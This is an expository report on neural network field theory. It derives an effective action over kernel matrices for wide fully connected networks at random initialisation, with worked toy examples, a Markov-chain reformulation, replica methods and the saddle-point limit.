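# Neural network field theory: an effective action for wide networks at random initialisation

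## Random networks, random functions and what an action is

Neural network field theory describes what a neural network computes when its parameters are random numbers. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them until the function can do a task such as recognising a cat in a photograph. In practice, engineers start training from random parameter values, so an untrained network is a random function. Its output at a given input has a mean and a spread, and its outputs at two similar inputs tend to be similar. These properties depend on the network's width, its depth and the distribution of its parameters. The theory works out that dependence by averaging over the parameters, using methods that physicists developed for magnets and other systems with many interacting parts.

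Two research programmes are called neural network field theory. This report covers the one that uses field theory (roughly, the mathematics of random functions) to describe networks. The other looks for an architecture and a parameter distribution whose random functions reproduce a given physical theory. *Optimal Architecture and Fundamental Bounds in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) sets out this second aim, and *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width* (2026) shares it, despite its title.

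### A network, layer by layer

The simplest architecture is the fully connected network. An input x is a list of n₀ numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron in the first hidden layer forms a weighted sum of these numbers and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, then acts on it, and every neuron in the next layer receives the outcome. Common choices of φ are the hyperbolic tangent, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. In symbols:

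h_1 = W_1 x + b_1

h_ℓ = W_ℓ φ(h_{ℓ−1}) + b_ℓ, for ℓ = 2, …, L

y = W_{L+1} φ(h_L) + b_{L+1}

Here h_ℓ is the list of pre-activations in hidden layer ℓ, W_ℓ is a matrix of weights, b_ℓ is a list of biases, and φ acts on each entry separately. The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and L is the number of hidden layers. The output y has no activation function of its own.

A network's weights and biases start at independent random values so that its neurons differ. If they all started at zero, which would be simpler, the neurons in each layer would perform identical computations, and a layer of a thousand neurons would behave like a layer of one, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) explains. The usual choice, which the theory assumes, is to draw every weight from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and every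 bias from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_b². In the first layer, which receives n₀ signals instead of n, the weight variance is σ_w²/n₀.

Dividing the weight variance by n keeps the size of the signal from depending on the width of the layer. A pre-activation is a sum of n terms, each a random weight times an activation, and because the weights are independent with mean zero, the variances of the terms add. If the weights had variance 1 and the activations were of size about 1, the pre-activations in a layer of width 1,000 would have a standard deviation of about 32. A neuron that applies the hyperbolic tangent would then almost always output +1 or −1 to many decimal places. If the weights had variance 1/n² instead, the signal would shrink towards zero as the layer grew wider. A variance of 1/n avoids both problems, and *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*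 (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is also a common way to initialise networks in practice.

The same calculation for two inputs at once gives the quantity around which the whole theory turns. Label the inputs α and β, and hold the activations of layer ℓ−1 fixed. The two pre-activations of any one neuron in layer ℓ then have the covariance

C_ℓ(α, β) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/n) Σ_i φ(h_{ℓ−1,i}(α)) φ(h_{ℓ−1,i}(β)),

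where the sum runs over the n neurons of the previous layer. This matrix, with one row and one column per input, is the kernel. It records how similarly the previous layer responds to each pair of inputs. For the first layer the inputs themselves take the place of the activations, and the kernel is σ_b² + σ_w² x_α·x_β/n₀. Two images that point in nearly the same direction, as lists of numbers, give strongly correlated pre-activations; two perpendicular ones share only what the bias contributes.

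### Drawing weights draws a function

The weights and biases determine the network's output at every possible input, so each random draw of the parameters produces one entire function. Halverson (2026) argues in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that no draw is privileged over any other, so the fundamental object must be the statistics of the whole ensemble rather than the output of one freshly initialised network.

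To write those statistics down, choose a fixed set of inputs X = (x_1, …, x_m) and collect the corresponding outputs in Y. The network prior is the joint distribution of these outputs when the parameters, written θ for short, are random:

p(Y | X) = ∫ dθ p(θ) p(Y | X, θ).

With θ fixed, the output is deterministic, so the factor p(Y | X, θ) is a Dirac delta function, a spike of unit area at the one output that satisfies the network equations. *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks* (Segadlo, Epping and colleagues, 2021) starts from this integral. The distribution p(Y | X) is called a "prior", a term from Bayesian statistics, because it gives the probability of each input–output relation before any data arrive. Conditioning it on training examples yields predictions.

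The joint distribution matters because the same weights process every input, which correlates the outputs. Segadlo and colleagues use the term "replicas", borrowed from the physics of disordered materials, for copies of the network that have identical weights but each receive a different input.

One could estimate a network prior numerically by initialising a million networks, feeding each the same ten inputs, and collecting the outputs in a ten-dimensional histogram. Calculating the distribution of those ten outputs analytically requires an integral over every parameter, and a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of width 1,000 and one output has 2,788,001 parameters. The calculation is feasible because the parameters are Gaussian and the outputs depend on them only through sums over many neurons.

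### Gaussian integrals, moments and cumulants

A Gaussian variable z with mean zero and variance K has a density proportional to exp(−z²/2K), and the area under that curve is √(2πK). For several variables K becomes a covariance matrix, the density is proportional to exp(−½ zᵀK⁻¹z), and the normalising constant is the square root of the determinant of 2πK. One further identity does most of the work in the derivations. Writing ⟨…⟩ for an average,

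⟨exp(jz)⟩ = exp(½Kj²).

Completing the square proves the identity. The exponent jz − z²/2K equals −(z − Kj)²/2K + ½Kj², and shifting the curve by Kj doesn't change the area under it. The identity also holds for imaginary j, and Segadlo and colleagues use that form to average over the weights.

The left-hand side is an example of a moment generating function, Z(j) = ⟨exp(jz)⟩. Differentiate it r times, set j to zero, and the r-th moment ⟨zʳ⟩ drops out. With several variables there is one j for each, and jz becomes the sum of the products. Moments have an inconvenient habit, though: the high ones repeat information that the low ones already contain. If two variables are independent, the average of their product is just the product of their averages, which is nothing new. Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, motivate the cure from exactly this case. For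 independent variables Z is a product, so its logarithm W(j) = ln Z(j) is a sum, and a sum has no mixed terms. The derivatives of W at j = 0 are the cumulants. The first is the mean and the second the variance (or the covariance, for two variables). For a variable whose distribution is symmetric about zero the third vanishes and the fourth is

κ₄ = ⟨z⁴⟩ − 3⟨z²⟩².

For a Gaussian, W is ½Kj², so every cumulant above the second is zero. The variance alone determines the higher moments, such as ⟨z⁴⟩ = 3K², ⟨z⁶⟩ = 15K³ and ⟨z⁸⟩ = 105K⁴. With several variables, Wick's theorem gives each moment as a sum over every way of pairing the variables, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. A nonzero fourth cumulant is the simplest sign that a symmetric distribution is not Gaussian.

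A very small network shows that the outputs of a network need not be Gaussian even when all its weights are. Take one hidden layer of width n, a single input x = 1, no biases, σ_w = 1, and the trivial activation function φ(h) = h. The output is a sum of n products, each of a first-layer weight with variance 1 and a second-layer weight with variance 1/n. Averaging over the second-layer weights with the identity above, and then over the first, gives

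W(j) = −(n/2) ln(1 − j²/n) = j²/2 + j⁴/(4n) + …

The variance is 1 at any width. The fourth cumulant is 6/n, which is 6 for a single neuron and 0.06 for a hundred. *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (Halverson, 2024) shows more generally that the r-th cumulant of any normalised sum of n independent, identically distributed terms scales as n to the power 1 − r/2, so only the Gaussian part remains at infinite width.

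### The action

An action is another way of writing a probability distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability density, up to a constant:

p(z) ∝ exp(S(z)).

The constant does not matter because normalisation removes it. The sign convention, exp(S), follows Helias and Dahmen, and Segadlo and colleagues. Roberts and Yaida, and Halverson, write exp(−S) instead, which only flips the sign of every term in S. For a Gaussian the action is quadratic, S(z) = −½ zᵀK⁻¹z.

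The gain from taking a logarithm is that small departures from the Gaussian become small extra terms, which one can add and study one at a time. Take a single variable and add a quartic term:

S(z) = −z²/(2K) − (g/24) z⁴, with g small and positive.

To first order in g, the factor exp(−gz⁴/24) is 1 − gz⁴/24, and every average reduces to the Gaussian moments listed above. The normalising constant changes by the factor 1 − gK²/8. The variance becomes

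⟨z²⟩ = (K − 15gK³/24)/(1 − gK²/8) ≈ K − ½gK³,

and the fourth moment, by the same steps, becomes 3K² − 4gK⁴. Subtracting 3⟨z²⟩², which is 3K² − 3gK⁴ to this order, leaves

κ₄ ≈ −gK⁴.

The quartic term therefore gives z a nonzero fourth cumulant and shifts its variance away from K. Roberts and Yaida find the same two effects for many variables, with a four-index table of coefficients in place of g.

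Numbers give a feeling for how good the approximation is. With K = 1 and g = 0.1 the first-order formulas give a variance of 0.95 and a fourth cumulant of −0.1, while the full integrals give about 0.956 and −0.074. The variance is nearly right and the cumulant is off by a third, although g looked small. (Roberts and Yaida remark that no closed form exists for integrals of this kind. For one variable that is too strong, since a modified Bessel function gives the normalising constant exactly, but with many coupled variables an expansion is usually all there is.)

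A positive g penalises large values, which thins the tails and makes κ₄ negative. The toy network above had a positive κ₄, so it needs a negative g. But exp(S) then grows without limit at large z, so it is not a probability density. In that case the quartic action makes sense only as the first terms of an expansion that is good for typical outputs but unreliable for extreme ones.

### Why "free", why "interacting", and why not quantum

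Physicists call a theory with a quadratic action free and call the higher terms interactions, because free particles do not affect one another and interacting ones do. Roberts and Yaida translate this into statistics. The variables of a Gaussian may be correlated, but a rotation of the coordinates always makes them independent, and the action then splits into a sum of terms, one for each new variable. With a quartic term this generally fails, because a rotation of N variables has only about N² adjustable numbers, too few to eliminate the cross terms among about N⁴ quartic coefficients. Interaction, in this sense, means dependence that no rotation of the coordinates can remove. A single variable has no others to depend on, so physicists use the term self-interaction for the shift in its variance that g produced above.

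The weights are ordinary random numbers and the integrals are ordinary averages over them, so nothing here is quantum. Some of the vocabulary comes from quantum physics. For example, the variable j is called a "source" because it stands for particle currents there, and Helias and Dahmen explicitly keep the name without the physical meaning. A statistical field theory has to satisfy extra conditions before it describes a quantum system. One condition in Halverson's 2024 lectures is that the statistics stay the same when all the inputs shift by the same amount. An ordinary fully connected network violates this condition because the products x_α·x_β in its first kernel change under such a shift.

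A field is a function that assigns a value to every point of some space, and a random network defines one over the space of its inputs. But the network prior concerns only a fixed, finite set of inputs. For m inputs and one output, the "field" is therefore a list of m numbers, and every integral over it is an ordinary integral over m variables. Helias and Dahmen call this setting the field theory of N numbers, or of zero-dimensional fields, and they begin with it to keep the concepts separate from the difficulties of infinite dimensions. Those difficulties arise in the programme that builds physical theories out of networks. *Constructive Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) has to take limits of network distributions because, in two or more dimensions, the fields it aims to construct are too rough to be functions.

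## From random weights to an action for kernel matrices

The network prior is an integral over every weight and bias. Segadlo and colleagues convert it in five steps into an integral over a few small matrices: the kernels C_2, …, C_{L+1} and, for each kernel C_ℓ, a conjugate kernel C̃_ℓ that enforces its definition. The conversion is exact at any width, and approximation is needed only to evaluate the new integral.

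In what follows, i labels a neuron that receives signals, j labels a neuron in the layer before it, and α and β label the m inputs. The symbol φ_{ℓ,j}(α) is short for φ(h_{ℓ,j}(α)), the activation of neuron j in layer ℓ on input α. (The original paper writes g for σ_w and counts layers from zero.)

### The derivation in five steps

Step 1: write each layer's equation as a delta function. With the weights fixed, the pre-activation of neuron i on input α can take only one value, and the factor

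δ( h_{ℓ,i}(α) − Σ_j W_{ℓ,ij} φ_{ℓ−1,j}(α) − b_{ℓ,i} )

puts all the probability there. Multiply these factors over all neurons, hidden layers and inputs, with a similar factor for each output. The product is the joint distribution of everything the network computes, and integrating over the pre-activations leaves p(Y | X, θ).

In a feedforward network, each pre-activation appears with coefficient one in its own delta function, so the delta function integrates to one and needs no correction factor. In a recurrent network at equilibrium, each neuron's state depends on the states of others, which in turn depend on its own, so the delta function comes with a determinant. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025) study such networks in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* and drop the determinant, arguing that it is negligible when the network is large.

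Step 2: turn each delta function into a Fourier integral. The identity is

δ(z) = ∫ dz̃/(2πi) exp(z̃z),

where z̃ runs along the imaginary axis. Every delta function needs an auxiliary variable of its own, so there is one response field h̃_{ℓ,i}(α) for each neuron in each layer on each input, and one ỹ for each output. The number of variables has doubled, which looks like a step backwards. But the weights, which sat inside a delta function, now sit in an exponent, and they appear there only to the first power. That is the form in which a Gaussian average is easy.

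The variable h̃ is called the response field because its correlations with other quantities measure how their averages respond to a small shift in a neuron's pre-activation. Adding a small number ε to the pre-activation of one neuron on one input shifts the argument of the delta function by −ε and multiplies the integrand by exp(−εh̃). To first order, this changes the average of any quantity O by −ε⟨O h̃⟩. Helias and Dahmen derive the same relation for systems that evolve in time. Setting O = 1 gives ⟨h̃⟩ = 0, because the shift cannot change the total probability.

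Step 3: average over the weights and biases. A single weight W_{ℓ,ij} appears in the exponent multiplied by −Σ_α h̃_{ℓ,i}(α) φ_{ℓ−1,j}(α). The identity ⟨exp(jz)⟩ = exp(½Kj²), with K = σ_w²/n, replaces the weight by

exp( (σ_w²/2n) [Σ_α h̃_{ℓ,i}(α) φ_{ℓ−1,j}(α)]² ).

Each bias contributes exp(½σ_b² [Σ_α h̃_{ℓ,i}(α)]²) in the same way. Expanding the squares and collecting the terms for all the weights and biases of layer ℓ gives

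exp( ½ Σ_i Σ_{α,β} h̃_{ℓ,i}(α) [ σ_b² + (σ_w²/n) Σ_j φ_{ℓ−1,j}(α) φ_{ℓ−1,j}(β) ] h̃_{ℓ,i}(β) ).

The term in square brackets is the kernel C_ℓ(α, β). The weights no longer appear, and neuron i depends on the previous layer only through sums of φφ over all the neurons in that layer.

This step is simple because the weights are Gaussian. For other distributions, Helias and Dahmen give the general formula, in which every cumulant of the weights adds a term to the exponent. If the weights are drawn from a fixed distribution and divided by √n, their fourth cumulant is proportional to 1/n², and summing over j gives a term of order 1/n for each receiving neuron. Non-Gaussian weights therefore leave the leading behaviour at large width unchanged but alter the finite-width corrections. They also introduce further collective variables, such as the layer average of φ⁴.

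Step 4: name the sums and enforce the names. So far C_ℓ is only shorthand. Written out, the exponent contains products of two response fields from one layer and two activations from the layer before, and nobody can do that integral directly. Segadlo and colleagues therefore make C_ℓ an integration variable in its own right and add a delta function that forces it to equal the sum it stands for, a device they trace to the dynamical theory of spin glasses (magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths). For one pair of inputs the Fourier form of the constraint is, up to a constant,

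∫ dC̃_ℓ(α,β) exp( −n C̃_ℓ(α,β) [C_ℓ(α,β) − σ_b²] + σ_w² C̃_ℓ(α,β) Σ_j φ_{ℓ−1,j}(α) φ_{ℓ−1,j}(β) ).

The conjugate kernel C̃_ℓ is integrated along the imaginary axis, like the response fields, and plays the same role for the kernel as h̃ does for a pre-activation. C_ℓ is the variable to keep because, in a wide layer, an average over many weakly dependent neurons should fluctuate little, so an integral over C_ℓ should be much better behaved than one over individual neurons.

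Step 5: let the neurons decouple. After step 4 no term in the exponent contains two different neurons. Consider one neuron in layer ℓ. Its response fields appear at most quadratically, in the factor

exp( Σ_α h̃(α) h(α) + ½ Σ_{α,β} h̃(α) C_ℓ(α,β) h̃(β) ),

and integrating over them yields the Gaussian density of h = (h(1), …, h(m)) with mean zero and covariance C_ℓ. The same neuron also appears in the constraint for the next kernel. Averaging that factor over h gives

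⟨ exp( σ_w² Σ_{α,β} C̃_{ℓ+1}(α,β) φ(h(α)) φ(h(β)) ) ⟩.

Each of the layer's n neurons contributes the same factor, so the layer contributes that factor to the n-th power. We can write this as an exponential whose exponent is n times the logarithm of the single-neuron factor.

### The result

Collecting the terms for all layers gives the action:

S(C, C̃) = n Σ_{ℓ=2}^{L+1} { −Σ_{α,β} C̃_ℓ(α,β) [C_ℓ(α,β) − σ_b²] + ln ⟨exp( σ_w² Σ_{α,β} C̃_ℓ(α,β) φ(h(α)) φ(h(β)) )⟩ }

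The average in the term for layer ℓ is over a single neuron of layer ℓ−1, whose m pre-activations h are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C_{ℓ−1}. The inputs fix the first kernel, C_1, so it is not random. If the hidden layers have different widths, the factor n in the term for C_ℓ becomes the width of layer ℓ−1.

The logarithm is a cumulant generating function, the W of the previous section, for the products σ_w² φφ of one neuron. The activation function appears only in this term and is not expanded in powers of h, so the formula applies to a ReLU, which has a kink at zero, as well as to a hyperbolic tangent.

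The output layer goes through steps 1 to 3 like the others, and the integral over ỹ then produces a Gaussian. With y_i for the values of output i on the m inputs, and N(y; 0, C) for the Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance C, the network prior is

p(Y | X) = ∫ dC dC̃ exp(S(C, C̃)) Π_i N(y_i; 0, C_{L+1}),

where the integration measure absorbs the constants. The outputs of a finite network are therefore Gaussian with a covariance matrix that is itself random. Ringel and colleagues reach the same picture by the same delta-function and Fourier steps, for a network with two hidden layers and a training loss in the exponent, and they describe finite-width effects as a fluctuating kernel. (They write exp(−S) and use real auxiliary variables, so their formulas differ in signs and in factors of i.)

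For the earlier network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of width 1,000 and one output, the joint distribution of the outputs on ten images starts as an integral over 2,788,001 parameters. After step 2, the integral also runs over 30,000 hidden pre-activations and as many response fields. The final integral runs over three random kernels and three conjugate kernels, each a symmetric ten-by-ten matrix with 55 independent entries, for a total of 330 variables. The total would be the same for a network ten times as wide, because the width is now a prefactor of the action. This allows a saddle-point approximation when the width is large.

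For fixed C and C̃, exp(S) is generally a complex number because the conjugate kernel C̃ is imaginary. It becomes a probability density for the kernels only after integration over C̃. Segadlo and colleagues also assume that the number of outputs stays fixed as n grows. Otherwise the Gaussian factors for the outputs would become as important as the action, and one could no longer treat them as a small addition to it.

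### One hidden layer

With L = 1 there is one random kernel, C_2, which sets the covariance of the outputs. Dropping the subscript,

S(C, C̃) = n { −Σ_{α,β} C̃(α,β) [C(α,β) − σ_b²] + ln ⟨exp( σ_w² Σ_{α,β} C̃(α,β) φ(h(α)) φ(h(β)) )⟩ },

where h is Gaussian with the fixed covariance C_1(α,β) = σ_b² + σ_w² x_α·x_β/n₀.

The toy network of the previous section provides a check. It has one input x = 1, no biases, σ_w = 1 and φ(h) = h, so C_1 = 1 and both C and C̃ are single numbers. The Gaussian average is ⟨exp(C̃h²)⟩ = (1 − 2C̃)^{−1/2}, and the action becomes

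S(C, C̃) = n { −C̃C − ½ ln(1 − 2C̃) }.

Integrating exactly over C̃ gives a density for C proportional to C^{n/2−1} exp(−nC/2). This is a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, rescaled by 1/n, as expected for the average of n squared standard Gaussians. Given C, the output has the moment generating function exp(½Cj²). Averaging this over C gives (1 − j²/n)^{−n/2}, whose logarithm, −(n/2) ln(1 − j²/n), matches the result of the direct calculation over the weights.

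With a hyperbolic tangent there is no such closed form. But for one input, the average inside the logarithm is a one-dimensional integral whatever the layer's width, and a computer can evaluate it quickly.

### Replicas, with and without the limit

For a fixed draw of the weights, the m replicas of the network, one for each input, are independent, since the network's response to one input has no effect on its response to another. Averaging over the shared weights couples them. For one weight and two inputs, step 3 produces the square [h̃_i(α)φ_j(α) + h̃_i(β)φ_j(β)]², which contains the cross term 2h̃_i(α)h̃_i(β)φ_j(α)φ_j(β). These cross terms produce the off-diagonal entries of the kernel.

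If each copy of the network had its own weights and biases, the average would produce two separate squares and no cross term, and the same photograph given twice would produce two unrelated outputs. With shared parameters, the four kernel entries for a repeated input are equal, so the two pre-activations have correlation one and the two outputs coincide.

In the physics of spin glasses the word "replica" usually refers to a bolder manoeuvre. There the probability of a state is exp(S)/Z, and the normalising constant Z depends on the random interactions in the material. Physicists get measurable averages by differentiating ln Z, so they need the average of a logarithm, which is hard to calculate. The replica trick uses the identity

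ln Z = lim_{Q→0} (Z^Q − 1)/Q.

For a whole number Q, Z^Q is the normalising constant of Q copies of the system, and its average is often manageable. One computes that average for Q = 1, 2, 3 and so on, treats Q in the resulting formula as a real number, and lets it go to zero. Ringel and colleagues point out that the extension from whole numbers is not unique, since one could add a multiple of sin(πQ), which vanishes at every whole Q. They use the simplest extension, which typically suffices.

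Their example, a single variable z with density proportional to exp(−z²/2 + az), also shows why averaging Z itself gives the wrong answer. Suppose a is random with mean 1 and variance ½. For a given a, the mean of z is a, so averaging over a gives 1. The normalising constant is Z = √(2π) exp(a²/2). Averaging Z before taking the logarithm therefore gives each a an extra weight exp(a²/2), which favours large values and produces a mean of 2. The replica trick removes this weight and gives the correct mean of 1.

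A network prior never has this problem. For every draw of the weights, p(Y | X, θ) is a product of delta functions that integrates to one. The normalising constant is therefore always 1, no draw receives extra weight, and the plain average over θ is the quantity we want. The number of replicas is fixed at the number of inputs. Mato and colleagues work in the same way. They want products of averages over a noise source, taken for one set of connections and then averaged over the connections. For each factor, they use one copy of the network, with common weights and separate noise, and they never take the number of copies to zero.

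A spin-glass physicist studies one piece of material but averages over hypothetical ones, in the hope that the quantity of interest is self-averaging, meaning that it hardly varies from sample to sample in a large system. In the Bayesian setting, as Segadlo and colleagues note, the average over weights is instead part of the definition of the prior, so it doesn't rely on self-averaging. For trained networks, Ringel and colleagues do use the limit of zero copies to average over random training sets, because the normalising constant after training depends on the data.

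### The same action as a Markov chain

There is a way to arrive at S(C, C̃) that uses no response fields. Suppose that the kernel C_ℓ is known. Each pre-activation in layer ℓ is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed activations, plus a Gaussian bias, so it is exactly Gaussian. Different neurons have different weights. The n neurons of the layer are therefore n independent draws from the same m-dimensional Gaussian distribution with covariance C_ℓ, and this holds at any width, with no central limit theorem involved. The next kernel is

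C_{ℓ+1}(α,β) = σ_b² + σ_w² × (the average of φ(h(α)) φ(h(β)) over those n draws).

The distribution of C_{ℓ+1} depends on earlier kernels only through C_ℓ, so the kernels C_1, C_2, …, C_{L+1} form a Markov chain, with depth playing the role of time. The randomness at each step comes from estimating an average with n samples, so it shrinks as n grows.

This also lets us sample the outputs of a network of width 1,000 on ten images without generating its million-entry weight matrices. We draw 1,000 ten-dimensional Gaussian vectors, apply φ, average the products to get the next kernel, and repeat.

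To recover the action, write down the density of one step. A density is the inverse Fourier transform of its generating function, and the generating function of a sum of n independent, identical terms is the n-th power of the generating function of one term. Hence

P(C_ℓ | C_{ℓ−1}) = ∫ dC̃_ℓ exp( n { −Σ_{α,β} C̃_ℓ(α,β) [C_ℓ(α,β) − σ_b²] + ln ⟨exp( σ_w² Σ_{α,β} C̃_ℓ(α,β) φ(h(α)) φ(h(β)) )⟩ } ).

The exponent is the layer-ℓ term of the action. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability density of a whole path of kernels, from the first random one to the last, and S is the exponent of that path weight before the integrals over C̃. So C̃_ℓ is simply the Fourier variable for one step of the chain. (If there are more inputs than neurons, the random part of the kernel cannot have full rank, and P is concentrated on a thinner set of matrices. The averages that follow from the formula remain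 correct.)

For a ReLU network and a single input, one can write out both sides. Given C_{ℓ−1}, a pre-activation is negative with probability ½, and φ² is then zero. Otherwise φ² is the square of a Gaussian. If k of the n neurons are active, then

C_ℓ = σ_b² + (σ_w² C_{ℓ−1}/n) χ²_k,

where k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses, and χ²_k is a sum of k squared standard Gaussians. On the side of the action, the average inside the logarithm is ½ + ½(1 − 2σ_w² C̃_ℓ C_{ℓ−1})^{−1/2}. The binomial theorem expands its n-th power into one term for each k, and those terms are the generating functions of the distributions just listed, with the right probabilities. The extreme case k = 0 is a layer in which every neuron is silent. It occurs with probability 2^{−n}, about one in a thousand at width ten, and the next layer then receives nothing but its own biases.

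Each step in the chain has a density that integrates to one over C_ℓ, so the density of the whole path is also normalised. The same result follows from the action, where integrating over the last kernel, C_{L+1}, forces C̃_{L+1} to zero. The logarithm in that layer's term is then ln 1 = 0, so the whole term vanishes, leaving the action of a network with one layer fewer. The argument repeats down to the first layer. This is also why C̃ = 0 is the relevant value at the saddle point.

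### Whether the formalism is needed

For a fully connected feedforward network, the delta functions, response fields and conjugate kernels add no content beyond what can be derived in a paragraph of elementary probability. The chain and the action describe exactly the same distribution, so any fact about the kernels that follows from one also follows from the other. Much of the literature also did without the formalism. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, observe that many papers on signal propagation in deep networks are labelled "mean-field theory" but obtain their Gaussian distributions from the central limit theorem alone.

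The action offers a modest advantage by making certain calculations shorter. It puts all layers into one exponent with a single large number in front, so one expansion in 1/n covers the whole network. Segadlo and colleagues contrast their method, which treats all layers at once and doesn't need to truncate at intermediate ones, with earlier perturbative calculations that went layer by layer. Someone working with the chain could get the same corrections by propagating the fluctuations of each kernel into the next. This would take more bookkeeping, but it is feasible for a network of this kind.

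The advantage is greater where the elementary argument fails, as it does for recurrent networks. A recurrent network uses the same weight matrix at every time step, so later activations depend on the weights that multiply them, and the kernels of successive time steps no longer form a Markov chain. In the derivation, only the averages in step 3 change. Averaging over a shared weight now gives a square that contains products of terms from different times as well as different inputs. The other steps are unchanged, except that there is a kernel for each pair of times.

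The derivation also leaves no coefficients to fit, since σ_w, σ_b, φ and the inputs determine every term of S(C, C̃). Grosvenor and Jefferson distinguish their own approach, which builds the action from the network's equations, from work that posits a general action compatible with the network's symmetries and fits its coefficients to experiments. Deriving the action requires averaging over the weights, whereas a fitted action can describe a network for which nobody can perform that average.

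Grosvenor and Jefferson also report that the central limit theorem and the saddle point of their action give different correlation functions even at infinite width, although both give the same condition for critical initialisation. Their model is a stochastic differential equation in continuous time. For discrete layers with independent weights, however, the action is an exact rewriting of the chain, so any disagreement between the two would mean that one of the calculations contains a mistake.

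### Where the method comes from

Helias and Dahmen trace the ingredients to the 1970s, when Martin, Siggia and Rose, followed by De Dominicis and by Janssen, developed a path-integral formalism for classical systems with noise. They developed it because the elaborate methods that existed for quantum systems had no counterpart for classical variables driven by random forces. Like step 1, the formalism starts from delta functions, which here impose an equation of motion at each instant, and it introduces response fields through a Fourier integral.

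An older formulation, the Onsager-Machlup path integral, has no response fields. It assigns each path a weight whose exponent contains the square of the equation of motion. Helias and Dahmen explain that this makes systems with random interactions harder to treat, because the interactions are inside the square. With response fields, the interactions appear only to the first power, so one can average over them directly.

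Sompolinsky and Zippelius derived a theory of this type for the dynamics of spin glasses. It replaces the whole material with a single spin in a fluctuating field, and the spin's own statistics determine those of the field. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers applied the technique to neural networks. They studied a network of N units with continuous dynamics, tanh activation and random couplings of variance g²/N, and reduced it to one unit driven by Gaussian noise whose correlations must be consistent with the unit's own activity. Their paper appeared in a journal with tight page limits and left out most of the derivation. According to Helias and Dahmen, much later work in neuroscience started from the result without returning to its origin. They published a reconstruction, and Crisanti confirmed to them that it largely matches the original calculation. The original authors have since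 published an extended version of their paper.

In that reconstruction the steps above are easy to recognise. The collective variable is

Q_1(t, t′) = (g²/N) Σ_j φ(x_j(t)) φ(x_j(t′)),

where x_j(t) is the state of unit j at time t, and a conjugate variable Q_2 enforces its definition. Two times take the place of two inputs. One detail differs: the units of the 1988 model have no connections to themselves, which leaves behind a correction of order 1/N that Helias and Dahmen neglect. The feedforward derivation has no counterpart to it and drops nothing. And because time is continuous in the older model, Q_1 is a function of two real variables, a field in the proper sense. For a network with finitely many layers and inputs it shrinks to a finite set of matrices.

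## The saddle point: why infinitely wide networks are Gaussian

The width n enters the action S(C, C̃) only as a prefactor. When n is large, a small change in the kernels changes exp(S) by an enormous factor, so almost all of the integral comes from near a single point. The saddle-point method finds that point and evaluates the integral there.

### Laplace's method

The simplest version, which Laplace published in 1774, deals with real integrals of the form ∫ exp(n g(u)) du. Suppose g has its maximum at u*. Near the maximum g is close to a parabola, g(u*) − ½|g″(u*)|(u − u*)², so the integrand is close to a Gaussian of variance 1/(n|g″(u*)|), and

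∫ exp(n g(u)) du ≈ exp(n g(u*)) √(2π/(n|g″(u*)|)).

The parabola leaves out the cubic and higher terms of g. The peak has a width of about 1/√n, so across it the cubic term in the exponent has size n × n^{−3/2} = n^{−1/2}. This term is odd about u*, so its first-order contributions from the two sides of the peak cancel. The largest remaining corrections come from the quartic term and the square of the cubic term, both of size 1/n.

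Factorials provide a test, since n! is the integral of tⁿ exp(−t) over positive t. Substituting t = nu gives

n! = n^{n+1} ∫ exp(n(ln u − u)) du.

Here g(u) = ln u − u has its maximum at u = 1, where g = −1 and g″ = −1. The method gives Stirling's formula, n! ≈ √(2πn) nⁿ exp(−n).

| n | n! | Saddle-point value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.922 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,598,696 | 0.83% |
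| 100 | 9.3326 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 9.3248 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 0.083% |

If u has a density proportional to exp(n g(u)), the average of a smooth function f(u) is f(u*) up to an error of order 1/n, because the square root appears in both the integral and the normalising constant and cancels. The network prior has this form because it is the average of a Gaussian density for the outputs over a random kernel.

In the toy network with one input, φ(h) = h and a single hidden layer, the kernel C has a density proportional to C^{n/2−1} exp(−nC/2), which peaks more sharply around C = 1 as the width n grows. Replacing the average over C by its value at C = 1 gives a standard Gaussian output, with density 0.3989 at y = 0. The exact density there quickly approaches this value, falling from 0.4323 at width 10 to 0.4020 at width 100 and 0.3992 at width 1,000.

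### From a peak to a saddle

In the toy network one can integrate over C̃ exactly and apply Laplace's method to what remains. In general C̃ stays in the integral, and since it runs along the imaginary axis, exp(S) is complex and has no peak in the ordinary sense. The toy network shows what to do about this. Its exponent is

n{ −C̃C − ½ ln(1 − 2C̃) }.

For a given C, the derivative of the exponent with respect to C̃ vanishes at C̃* = ½(1 − 1/C), which is real and so lies off the imaginary axis unless C = 1. The exponent has a minimum at C̃* along the real axis. It has a maximum there along the line parallel to the imaginary axis, because a step in that direction is a multiple of i, so its square is negative and the curvature changes sign. The surface around C̃* is therefore shaped like a saddle, which gives the saddle point its name.

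Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, use the freedom to slide the integration path sideways until it runs over the pass. Sliding it doesn't alter the integral as long as it crosses no singularity. On the new path the integrand is largest at C̃*, and farther out it oscillates so fast that the contributions cancel. For the toy network this gives

P(C) ≈ exp(−nγ(C)), with γ(C) = ½(C − 1 − ln C),

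up to a prefactor that matters much less than the exponential. The exact density contains the same exponential. The function γ is the rate function: it is zero at C = 1 and positive everywhere else. For a kernel 50% above its typical value, exp(−nγ) is about 0.009 at width 100 and 3 × 10⁻²¹ at width 1,000.

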